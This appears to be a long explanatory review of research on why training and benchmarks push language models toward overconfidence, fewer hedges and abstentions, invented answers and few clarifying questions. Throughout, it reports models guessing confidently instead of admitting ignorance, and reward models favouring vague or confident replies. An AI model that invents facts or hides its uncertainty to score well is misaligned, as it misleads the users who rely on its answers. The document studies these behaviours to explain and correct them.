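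The experiment therefore establishes that a model states higher confidence when its reward favours high stated confidence than when it doesn't. It is weaker evidence about where the original bias came from. PPO-M shows that labels can teach a reward model how to treat confidence, but as Leng and colleagues point out, ordinary preference data rarely contain explicit confidence scores. The reward models must have generalised from something else, perhaps judges' reactions to hedges in prose or associations from the base model's original training.

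The fix is also fragile. Most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers trained the reward model on the ordinary preference loss alongside the new one. For Llama's direct answers on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, ECE was 0.229 with both losses, 0.121 with PPO-M, and 0.222 with the original reward model. Combining PPO-M and PPO-C didn't help either.

The same idea works with DPO, where there is no separate reward model to correct. Leng and colleagues added the two confidence terms to the DPO loss and further trained an existing DPO version of Mistral. On direct answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the model's ECE fell from 0.29 to 0.10. Further training on the same pairs without the confidence terms lowered it only to 0.21.

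### When the right answer has a hedge

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested doubt expressed in ordinary wording rather than as a confidence score at the end of a response. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before answers to questions from four benchmarks and compared the scores with those for answers that began with "The answer is". Four of their five reward models were recent and strong, including the one that led a major leaderboard at the time, and the fifth was an older model based on DeBERTa.

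They argue that a reward model with some knowledge of the subject should rank the four possible answers like this:

$$r(\text{right}) \;\ge\; r(\text{right, hedged}) \;\ge\; r(\text{wrong, hedged}) \;\ge\; r(\text{wrong})$$

A reward model may prefer an unhedged right answer to a hedged one. This preference becomes harmful when the model ranks an unhedged wrong answer above a hedged right answer, or above a hedged version of the same wrong answer.

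Both happened often. Hedging the right answer lowered the reward models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The next table shows the drop for each model, and how often a hedged right answer beat a plain wrong one on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The figures after the arrows come from a correction explained below.

| Reward model | Average accuracy lost to the hedge (points) | Hedged right answer beats plain wrong answer on MMLU |
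|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 → 0.8 | 46% → 73% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 → 1.8 | 56% → 80% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 → −1.5 | 31% → 78% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 → 0.5 | 57% → 81% |
| DeBERTa | 9.4 → −3.6 | 46% → 51% |

Skywork-Llama-8B, the leaderboard's top model, did worse than chance on these MMLU pairs. When both answers were wrong and only one was hedged, it preferred the hedged one just 2% of the time. The AllenAI model was an exception to the general pattern on PlausibleQA, a set of questions with believable wrong answers, where it preferred the hedged wrong answer 63% of the time.

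These results are more worrying than a preference between two copies of an answer that differ only in a hedge, because the penalty for hedging was often larger than the reward for being right. They come from complete answers and agree with Zhou and colleagues' finding that an older reward model strongly preferred plain openings.

### Removing the bias from a reward model

Fein and colleagues then removed most of the penalty without retraining. Before a reward model produces a score, it represents the text as a long list of numbers, $h$, which a final layer turns into the score. The researchers averaged these lists for hedged answers and for plain ones, took the difference, and scaled it to length one. This gave a direction, $p$, that separates hedged from plain wording. They removed the part of $h$ that lies along it:

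$$h' = h - (p^{\top}h)\,p$$

The final layer then scores $h'$, so two texts that differ only along $p$ get the same score. Each hedged answer was paired with an unhedged one with the same content, so $p$ should mostly capture the hedge. The intervention can't remove a preference that depends on context in a more complicated way, and it largely failed on sycophancy. The table shows that it worked for hedges, which suggests that the penalty depends on wording in a fairly simple way.

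Average accuracy on RewardBench2, a broader test, stayed at 70.1% after the correction, so the penalty doesn't seem to have helped the reward models recognise good answers there. The penalty had hidden useful information about whether a model could identify the right answer. Before the correction, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the plain version of a right MMLU answer about 99% of the time, whether or not it could identify that answer as right. Afterwards, it preferred the plain version 65% of the time when it could identify the answer and 34% when it could not, which is roughly what a good judge of doubt should do.

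Removing a direction can also make a reward model's confidence preferences less informative. In a separate test, the researchers labelled answers with low, medium or high confidence and measured how well the label each reward model preferred correlated with whether the model could pick out the right answer. A similar correction raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B, whose preferences had been more informative to begin with. At half strength, the correction left Skywork-Llama-8B's correlation unchanged.

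The study mainly covers questions with known answers, and Fein and colleagues didn't train an assistant with the reward models corrected for hedging. The study therefore shows a bias in the reward, but only experiments like those of Leng and colleagues can show how that bias affects an assistant.

### Long answers and vague ones

Critics say that preference training rewards answers that look complete as well as confident, but the evidence is more mixed for completeness. Fein and colleagues had another model lengthen correct maths solutions from an average of 171 words to 477, then tested whether the reward models chose each version over an incorrect solution. DeBERTa chose the short correct solution about half the time and the long one 84% of the time, which is the familiar bias towards length. All four newer models chose the correct solution less often when it was long. The AllenAI model's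 accuracy fell from 81% with the short solution to 56% with the long one, and Skywork-Qwen-8B's fell from 85% to 71%.

The developers of these models had curated their training data to avoid a preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected. But padding a maths solution doesn't make it more complete, so the result doesn't show that reward models penalise thorough answers. On the more varied responses in RewardBench2, the newer models still scored longer ones higher, perhaps because the better responses were longer.

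*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested an earlier generation of reward models. It used GPT-4o to rewrite answers to strengthen one feature, such as length, then to rewrite them again to weaken it, and compared the two rewritten versions. The reward models picked the longer version about 60% of the time, while people picked it 34% of the time.

They also picked vague answers about 61% of the time and disagreed with human judges on more than half of those pairs. The judges were three of the researchers, because the questions were about language-processing research and required expertise. Vagueness in this study means making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones, and has little to do with hedging. In the payment example, a vague reply might be "Your supplier payments are progressing in line with the agreed terms", which expresses no doubt but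 gives the user nothing they could easily check.

This complicates the claim that reward models favour bold assertions. Under a reward that penalises hedges, a model could score well by inventing a date for the payment or by giving a fluent but vague answer. The vague answer would be less dangerous in a single reply, but it would still hide that the model does not know the date. Formatting may explain part of the preference for vague answers. The paper's example of one goes through a series of labelled topics, and the models in the study picked list-like answers almost 90% of the time.

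Bharadwaj and colleagues also suggest that reward models exaggerate patterns in their training data. Across the five features they tested, the correlation with human preferences was weak and negative (−0.12), while the correlation with a reward model's preferences was stronger and positive (+0.36). These figures can be compared fairly because people and the model judged the same rewritten pairs. Comparing a reward model with its training labels is less reliable, because ordinary pairs differ in many ways at once and any single feature looks weaker in the labels than it does in isolation. For example, in a sample of the training pairs where only one response was a list, annotators chose the list 65.5% of the time, far less often than the reward models did in the rewritten pairs. But people who saw the rewritten pairs preferred lists about as often as the models did. The same is probably true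 of hedges, so the 47% figure may understate how much judges dislike them.

### How training multiplies a small gap

A reward model's score affects an assistant only through training, and there even a small gap can have a large effect. The objective that RLHF maximises, reward minus $\beta$ times the drift from the reference model, has a known best solution:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

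The best policy takes the reference model's probability for each response and multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Dividing the formula for a hedged answer by the formula for its plain twin gives the new odds of hedging:

$$\frac{\pi^{*}(\text{hedged})}{\pi^{*}(\text{plain})} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{hedged})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{plain})}\; e^{-\Delta r/\beta}$$

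Here $\Delta r$ is the plain answer's reward minus the hedged answer's. Suppose judges pick the plain answer 55% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, $\Delta r$ is then the logarithm of 0.55/0.45, or about 0.20. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the exponent is about −2, and the odds of hedging fall by a factor of about 7.4. If the reference model hedges 30% of the time, its odds of hedging are 0.43. The trained model's odds are then 0.058, so it hedges about 5% of the time.

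The judges' odds of 55 to 45 have in effect been raised to the tenth power, because $1/\beta$ is 10. A smaller $\beta$ raises them further. Starting from the same 30%, the formula gives these hedging rates:

| Judges pick the plain version | Lead in reward | Hedging rate at β = 0.1 | Hedging rate at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | −0.08 | 49% | 68% |
| 53% | 0.12 | 11% | 4% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 5% | 0.8% |
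| 60% | 0.41 | 0.7% | 0.01% |

The 53% row roughly matches the older text datasets and the 48% row VLFeedback, where the AI judge slightly preferred hedged descriptions of images. Training can therefore magnify a preference in either direction, whether or not it is justified.

A 55% majority for plain answers can also come from very different groups of judges. All of them might lean slightly towards plain answers, or one in ten might always reject a hedge while the rest choose at random. The reward model gives plain answers the same lead in both cases, so a dislike held by a tenth of the judges could remove most of the assistant's hedges.

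Developers sometimes skip this kind of training and instead sample several answers, keeping the one with the highest score. How much higher unhedged answers score may then not matter. If four candidates have the same content and differ only in whether they hedge, a hedged answer is chosen only when all four hedge. If each answer has a 30% chance of hedging, that happens 0.8% of the time.

### Why the formula is not a forecast

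The calculation assumes that the reward model has learned exactly the judges' average preference and applies the same lead to every answer, but real leads vary. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives a more general condition that also applies to hedging. A behaviour becomes more common if the responses that show it have a higher average value of $e^{r/\beta}$ than the responses that don't. When $\beta$ is small, a few responses with extremely high scores can dominate this average, so a behaviour can become more common without having a higher average reward. A few very high-scoring hedged answers could, in principle, make hedging more common even if judges usually prefer plain answers.

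Their formula also shows that the change is small when the reference model almost always or almost never behaves in a given way. For example, if the model almost never hedges, training has few hedges to remove.

The value of $\beta$ means little without the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$, and reward models use very different scales. Fein and colleagues found that one Skywork model scored preferred responses in RewardBench2 an average of 20.2 points above rejected ones, while the AllenAI model scored them an average of 2.8 points above. Leng and colleagues set the penalty at 0.01 for Llama and 0.05 for Mistral. With penalties this small, the formula, taken literally, would predict that almost any consistent dislike of hedges eliminates them.

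That doesn't happen, mainly because the formula describes the end point of unlimited training with a perfectly flexible model, and developers stop much earlier. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model for 600 steps with GRPO, a relative of PPO, and with $\beta$ at 0.02. Their reward model, Skywork-Llama-8B, had been 27 points less accurate when right answers were hedged. Even so, the trained model's stated confidence didn't change, and neither did its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions.

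This is a counterexample to the idea that a biased reward model always produces an overconfident assistant. It also fits the mixed results for ordinary PPO, where the training prompts included no request for confidence scores, so the reward model had none to evaluate. But the study measured stated confidence, so it doesn't show whether the model dropped hedges from its prose.

The model did become more confident when Lamparth and colleagues tried to discourage long answers by subtracting a penalty for each token from the reward. As they increased the penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens and stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the drop.

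The researchers expect length penalties to discourage hedging, since hedges add words and an answer without them sounds more confident. If so, an assistant rewarded for brevity can become overconfident even when no judge objects to doubt. Reward models that have learned to give long answers lower scores might have the same effect as an explicit penalty, but neither study tested this.

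## Other parts of training that also reward guessing

Training can make a model overconfident even when no judge dislikes doubt. Rewarding a model for right answers also concentrates its probability on one answer, and automatic checks usually give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer. Tülu 3 is an open model family with a version released after each training stage, so the effect of each stage can be roughly estimated. The preference stage produced a little under half of the rise in confident errors, but it also made the model decline more unanswerable questions of most kinds. The next stage, which used verifiable rewards, increased confident errors further and made the model decline fewer unanswerable questions.

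### What the early calibration plots measured

The best-known evidence that later training harms calibration is a pair of plots from OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, reprinted in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). The plots compare GPT-4's confidence with its accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The pretrained model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, but after reinforcement learning it no longer did.

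"Confidence" here means the probability that GPT-4 gave to the letters A, B, C and D. The plots don't show how sure GPT-4 would have said it was if asked, or how it would have worded an answer. They also can't isolate the effect of preference labels, because they compare the pretrained model with the finished one.

A year earlier, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had found the same problem in an assistant trained with RLHF, and had largely repaired it by changing one number. A language model gives each possible next token $i$ a raw score $z_i$ and converts the scores into probabilities, using a setting called temperature, $T$:

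$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities without changing their order. If a model gives "yes" 95% and "no" 5%, a temperature of 2.5 changes these to 76% and 24%. Kadavath and colleagues used 2.5 on several tests, and it largely fixed calibration on all of them. They called this a quick experiment and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might harm calibration in ways that temperature can't fix.

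The repair worked because RLHF had mostly made the model's probabilities too extreme rather than given it false beliefs. Pretraining rewards a model for matching frequencies, so if 60% of similar texts continue with A and 40% with B, the best prediction is 60% for A. If the model is instead rewarded for right answers, and A is right 60% of the time and B 40%, then always writing A earns an average of 0.6 points per question, while writing A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time earns 0.52. The reward therefore pushes the probability of writing A towards 100%, although the model has learned nothing new about whether A is right.

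The penalty for drifting from the reference model only partly limits this. In the formula for the best RLHF policy, with $\beta$ at 0.1, the odds of writing A rise from 1.5 to $1.5 \times e^{(0.6-0.4)/0.1}$, or about 11, so the model writes A 92% of the time. Its probability of writing A is then no longer an estimate of whether A is right.

If the model still has an estimate of how likely A is to be right, it may be able to report it in another way. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and other RLHF models to state their confidence. On three sets of questions, the stated figures were typically better calibrated than the models' token probabilities, often with half the ECE. However, the token probabilities were a poor baseline, and Leng and colleagues later showed that a biased reward can inflate stated confidence too.

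Later fixes suggest that the damage to calibration is uneven but that much of it can be undone. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, predicted a separate temperature for each token and improved on earlier calibration methods by 10% to 50%. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) used a small model that had only been pretrained to guide corrections to GPT-4o's confidence. This lowered its ECE from 21% to 7% without labelled answers.

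None of these fixes changes how confident an answer sounds. Zhou and colleagues set the temperature of RLHF models to the maximum and found that the models still used emphatic phrases more often than hedges.

### Which training stage makes errors confident

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, put 22,267 factual questions to each released version of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, which started from Llama 3.1. They counted an answer as confident if the average probability of its tokens (the geometric mean) was at least 0.95. The last two columns of this table come from their figures:

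| Version of the model | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that are wrong | Share of the total rise in confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 6.5% | 0.3% (63 answers) | 4% | |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 13.3% | 1.2% (258) | 8% | 25% |
| After preference training (DPO) | 21.3% | 2.8% (621) | 12% | 46% |
| After verifiable rewards | 24.6% | 3.8% (852) | 13% | 29% |

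Preference training contributed more to the rise than either of the other stages, but those two stages, which used no preference labels, together contributed more than half. The study also measured entropy, which is how widely a model spreads its probability over possible first tokens. Lower entropy means a more definite choice. Supervised fine-tuning contributed most to the fall in entropy, accounting for 48% of the total, compared with 40% for preference training and 13% for verifiable rewards.

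The table also shows that the model became surer of its right answers, so the rise in the number of confident errors exaggerates the harm. That number rose more than thirteenfold, but the share of confident answers that were wrong roughly tripled, from 4% to 13%. Even 13% doesn't prove overconfidence on its own, because a three-token answer can pass the 0.95 threshold with an overall probability of only 0.86.

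Another reason for caution is that the study's numbers are inconsistent. It reports 63 confident errors for the pretrained model in this comparison, but 38 and 23 in others that use the same benchmarks. Mistral 7B's accuracy falls after instruction training in one set of results and rises in another. Confident errors increase in every version of the comparison, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than its size.

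Huang and colleagues also tested whether the chat format causes the problem, by giving instruction-trained models the same plain prompts as the pretrained ones. Removing the chat format eliminated 49% of the increase in confident errors for Mistral 7B, 66% for Qwen3 8B and 85% for Llama 3 8B. They conclude that changes to the models' weights account for most of the increase, but that doesn't seem to hold for Qwen3 8B and Llama 3 8B. The format's effect isn't entirely separate from training, since the models presumably learned to respond to the format during training. But a developer who saw only the chat results could attribute too much of the increase to preference labels.

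The format might matter partly because it marks some text as the model's own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) attributes much of the miscalibration in instruction-trained models to the way they assess their own answers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a result in which such models were significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

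### Preference algorithms without biased labels

The rise during Tülu 3's preference stage could come from what the labels favour or from the way DPO learns from any labels. DPO's loss keeps falling as the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, however large the gap already is. Conflicting labels on the same pair would limit the gap, but most pairs have only one label. Training can therefore raise the model's confidence in one of two answers even when the pair concerns a fact the model hasn't learned.

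To test this, Huang and colleagues capped the lead, left the preference labels unchanged, and trained an instruction-trained Mistral 7B for ten passes through the data. With standard DPO, confident errors rose from 1,630 after the first pass to 2,409 after the eighth. With the cap, the model made 1,559 confident errors after the eighth pass, 35% fewer than with standard DPO, and its accuracy was 47.6% instead of 43.8%. The loss can therefore cause overconfidence even when the labels stay the same. After a single pass, though, the difference was only 39 errors, so the cap mostly prevents damage from unusually long training.

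*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) tested preference training on pairs that did not depend on human taste. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on identical data in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning produced well-calibrated confidence, while reinforcement learning and DPO made calibration worse. For classification tasks, each DPO pair set the right label against a random wrong one, so the pairs could not have favoured a confident tone. For trivia and grade-school maths, the rejected response was an empty string, so those pairs introduced a different bias by teaching the model that any answer is better than none.

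*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found a similar division in models descended from Mistral 7B. The pretrained model and the version with supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the version also trained with DPO. This is because, unlike DPO, pretraining and supervised fine-tuning use a "proper" loss, one that a model minimises by giving each continuation its true probability. However, a proper loss only makes a model match its training text. If the sample answers in supervised fine-tuning never express doubt, a model that matches them perfectly won't either, which may be why confident errors in Tülu 3 were already rising at that stage.

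Post-training does not always harm calibration. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) compared Qwen3 models before and after full post-training. The post-trained models had lower ECE and were better at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones, at every size and by all three methods of measuring confidence. Huang and colleagues, using different tests and measures, found the opposite for Qwen3 8B, whose ECE rose from 0.04 to 0.40.

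Results also depend on when confidence is measured. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) measured models' confidence before and after reasoning. The model trained with reinforcement learning was poorly calibrated before reasoning, but its confidence afterwards was the most useful of any model in the study for picking out reliable answers.

### Why scoring by accuracy rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues offer the main alternative to the preference-data explanation. They argue that pretraining makes models produce false statements, and that tests that mark every answer either right or wrong then discourage models from expressing uncertainty.

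The first half of the argument doesn't depend on errors in the training text. Suppose that every sentence in it is true. A model can learn spelling from patterns, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern. Kalai and colleagues imagine a test in which half the statements are true and half are random errors, and the model must sort them using its own probabilities. They show that

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

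Here $\mathrm{err}$ is the rate at which the model generates errors, and $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is the share of statements it sorts wrongly. $|\mathcal{V}|$ and $|\mathcal{E}|$ are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and $\delta$ measures how far the model's probabilities differ from those of its training text. A birthday has 364 wrong dates and one right one, so the middle term is tiny. If the model sorts 20% of such statements wrongly and $\delta$ is small, it generates errors at least about 40% of the time.

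A related result links a model's errors to how often facts appear in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

A finished assistant can avoid these errors. A model that always writes "I don't know" makes none, but its $\delta$ is large because its output doesn't resemble its training text. Kalai and colleagues conclude that a model that never invents facts must be poorly calibrated in this narrow sense. So a departure from the pretrained model's probabilities, like the one in the GPT-4 plots, isn't always a fault.

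The second half of their argument explains why later training hasn't removed the errors. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and $-t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer, where $t$ is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, the expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} \;=\; \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$, so the model should answer when its chance of being right exceeds $t$ and abstain when it is lower. With $t=0$, wrong answers carry no penalty, so guessing is worthwhile whenever the model has any chance of being right.

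Suppose an assistant thinks there is a 30% chance that the March payment arrived on the 4th. With $t=0$, giving that date scores 0.3 points on average and abstaining scores nothing, so it should answer. With $t=0.75$, a wrong answer loses 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints this as 2). Answering then scores $0.3 - 0.7 \times 3 = -1.8$ on average, so the assistant should say that it doesn't know, even though it is just as confident in the date as before.

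Most tests use $t=0$. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". These include SWE-bench, which checks whether a model's changes to software pass unit tests. The tenth, WildBench, uses an AI judge with a ten-point scale, but under its instructions the judge may still score an honest "I don't know" below a passable answer with invented facts. The two explanations overlap in WildBench, because the score depends on a judge's preferences.

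Running a benchmark doesn't change a model. The scores affect it only if developers use them to choose data and methods, or to decide which version to release. Kalai and colleagues say that developers do this throughout development, which is plausible, but their paper doesn't measure the effect. The example in OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, an article on the same research, shows the incentive more clearly than the effect. It compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last two rows apply the scoring rule to OpenAI's figures:

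| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Net score, wrong answers cost 1 point | −4 | −51 |
| Net score, wrong answers cost 3 points | −56 | −201 |

o4-mini answers slightly more questions correctly than the other model, but it also gives almost three times as many wrong answers. A developer who compared only their accuracy would still release o4-mini. The two models differ in many ways, though, so we can't conclude from this comparison that accuracy scores made o4-mini guess.

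*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the research published in *Nature*, tested whether models change their behaviour when told the stakes. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered the 4,326 SimpleQA questions with instructions equivalent to a penalty of 0, 1, 3 or 9 points for a wrong answer. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, unlike those in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, which kept answering. But they still didn't abstain enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores, so a model that abstained on every question would have scored higher. A negative score at a penalty of 9 means that fewer than 90% of the answers a model gave were right.

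The experiment also showed how the usual scoring can discourage a useful fix. Each model answered twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. Under ordinary scoring, this reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer watching accuracy would reject it. When the instructions stated the penalty, the same fix improved every model's score. At a penalty of zero, where abstaining makes no sense, each model instead picked the better of its two answers, which also helped.

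### What verifiable rewards do to "I don't know"

Training with verifiable rewards uses right-or-wrong scoring as the reward itself, so the scoring shapes the model directly rather than through developers' choices. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested how this affects abstention. They trained four models with PPO on about 40,000 competition maths problems. A right answer earned 1 point and anything else earned 0, even though every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know.

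The researchers then tested the models on unanswerable questions, including maths problems from which o3-mini had removed essential information. In one original problem, a number is erased from a list of consecutive whole numbers starting at 1, and the solver must find it from the average of the rest. Without "starting at 1", the problem has no single answer, but a model with the ordinary training assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

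Refusal rates fell substantially in all four models. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the rate on a set of unanswerable word problems fell from 30% to 8%. The researchers then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the point. These are the refusal rates after each kind of training:

| Model | Unanswerable word problems: ordinary → with 10% unanswerable | Unanswerable factual questions: ordinary → with 10% unanswerable |
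|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (pretrained only) | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (pretrained only) | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% |

Two of the models had no preference training before the experiment, but they also lost what little tendency to refuse they had. These results show that right-or-wrong rewards are enough to produce the problem, although Shi and colleagues suggest that preference data may cause it.

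The mixed reward is a less complete remedy than the table suggests. Under it, a model should refuse when it thinks a problem is more likely to be unanswerable than its solution is to be right. If it is sure that a problem is solvable, it should still guess, even with only a 5% chance of being right. The reward therefore trains models to recognise unanswerable problems, but gives no credit for admitting ignorance about answerable ones. The tests also included no answerable factual questions, so the refusal rates of 94% and 99% could partly reflect a habit of refusing anything that isn't maths. On the answerable maths tests, accuracy mostly fell by five points or less, but it fell by up to ten points on a set of 40 competition problems.

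*AbstentionBench* examined the same question in existing models, using over 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. One is how much prednisone to give a dog that needs 5 mg per kilogram, with no weight given for the dog. The researchers measured how often models abstained on these questions and tracked that rate across the training stages of Tülu 3.

Supervised fine-tuning and preference training mostly raised abstention, and training with verifiable rewards then lowered it. The main exception was questions that lack an essential detail, like the one about the dog. Tülu 3 got worse at these over training as a whole, with a sharp drop during supervised fine-tuning. The researchers suggest this happened because the training data contained few such questions.

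These results and Huang and colleagues' finding that confident errors more than doubled during the same preference stage can both hold, because the two studies measured different things. Preference training can teach a model to decline recognisable kinds of question, such as those with a false premise, while sharpening its probabilities on ordinary trivia. This counts against any simple claim that preference training makes models less willing to abstain. The claim could still hold for data dominated by helpfulness, because preference labels that give more credit to abstention should have a different effect.

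*AbstentionBench* also compared two reasoning models with the instruction-trained models they were made from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, even on maths and science questions. Both had been trained to imitate written reasoning from other models, so their own training included no verifiable rewards. They may have inherited the tendency to answer from models that were trained with such rewards, or copied it from examples that always end in an answer.

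Letting one of these models reason for up to 4,096 tokens instead of 512 raised its accuracy but left abstention unchanged or made it worse. The model often expressed uncertainty in its reasoning, then gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found the same gap in reasoning models, which detected internally that a problem had no solution but then failed to abstain. A right-or-wrong reward would produce this pattern because it scores only the final answer, regardless of any doubt that came before it.

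Those studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models show that current training doesn't have to produce the habit. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, which the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis now runs on new models. The net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones and doesn't penalise refusals, so answering raises a model's expected score only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of the questions a model didn't get right that it answered wrongly instead of abstaining.

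On the current leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%. Two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8%. So even a model with relatively little knowledge can have a low rate of guessing. The leaderboard can't show what training produced these low rates.

### Telling the causes apart

The possible causes predict different changes, and a different experiment would isolate each one:

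| Possible cause | What should change | Experiment that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Preference labels that penalise doubt | Hedges and abstentions become rarer after preference training | Same algorithm and prompts, with labels that credit justified doubt |
| Right-or-wrong rewards | Abstentions become rarer, but hedges can survive around a definite answer | Same tasks, with partial credit for abstaining |
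| Sharpening by the algorithm | Token probabilities rise, while wording need not change | Same labels, with a different loss |
| Chat format | Confidence is higher in a chat than in a plain prompt | Same model and questions, with a different format |

Researchers have run versions of all four experiments, though not always on the behaviour that matters most. For the first, Leng and colleagues changed only how the reward treated confidence, but they measured confidence scores rather than hedges or abstentions. Shi and colleagues came close to the second, but they changed the mix of problems as well as the reward. RLCR and Reinforced Hesitation, training methods designed to reward justified doubt, change the reward more directly. Huang and colleagues' capped version of DPO is a clean example of the third experiment, and their comparison of prompts is an example of the fourth.

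The evidence so far suggests that different symptoms have different causes. Right-or-wrong rewards are the more likely cause of the loss of abstention, because they reduced abstention in models with no preference training, while Tülu 3's preference stage mostly increased it. The training algorithm alone can sharpen token probabilities, whatever the labels favour. Preference labels and reward models are more likely than verifiable rewards to explain the loss of hedges in ordinary prose, because a program that compares a final answer with an answer key ignores the wording around it.

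None of these experiments can show how much each cause contributes when they act together, as they do in most assistants. Measuring this would take at least four models trained from the same starting point. Two would learn from preference labels that penalise doubt, and two from labels that credit it. Within each pair, one model would then get right-or-wrong rewards and the other would get credit for abstaining. Researchers would also need to measure wording, stated confidence, token probabilities and abstention separately in each model, because Tülu 3's preference stage moved two of these in opposite directions.

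## Why trained models ask few clarifying questions

A clarifying question helps only after the user answers it, but preference labels usually come from judges who see a single reply. Such judges may prefer an answer that guesses what the user meant. In one large dataset, replies that contained a question lost more often than they won. When researchers labelled replies by how the conversation turned out, models trained on those labels asked more questions. The evidence on agents is less specific. Agents from early 2026 often failed to ask for missing information, but newer ones do much better, and changing one coding agent's instructions and tools made it ask questions roughly nine times as often.

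### A question has nothing to show yet

Suppose a user with two suppliers asks whether "the supplier" has received the March payment. One reply picks a supplier and says that the payment arrived on 4 March. Another asks "Which supplier?" A judge comparing the two sees a finished answer next to a request for more work. If the user meant the other supplier, the first reply is useless or worse, but this becomes clear only after the judge has chosen. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that models tend to assume one meaning of an ambiguous request because judges compare replies without seeing how the conversation continues. InstructGPT's training episodes also ended after one response, so the reward could not take the user's next message into account.

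A judge could allow for this by imagining the rest of the conversation. That takes effort, though, and a judge who reads "the supplier" the way the model did won't notice any ambiguity.

Raters are also right to reject some clarifying questions. *Is That Clear?* (2026), an experiment on how such questions affect users, excluded irrelevant and badly worded ones because earlier research had linked question quality to user satisfaction.

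### Questions in preference data

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) reports how often questions appear in UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by an AI judge. At least one question appeared in 13.77% of preferred examples and 18.35% of rejected ones. By the arithmetic used earlier for hedges, the judge preferred about 43% of the replies that contained a question. The figure for hedges in the older text datasets was 47%.

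The search counted questions of every kind, including rhetorical ones and offers of more help, so the 43% may not apply to clarifying questions. Like the count of hedges, this count doesn't control for the quality of the replies.

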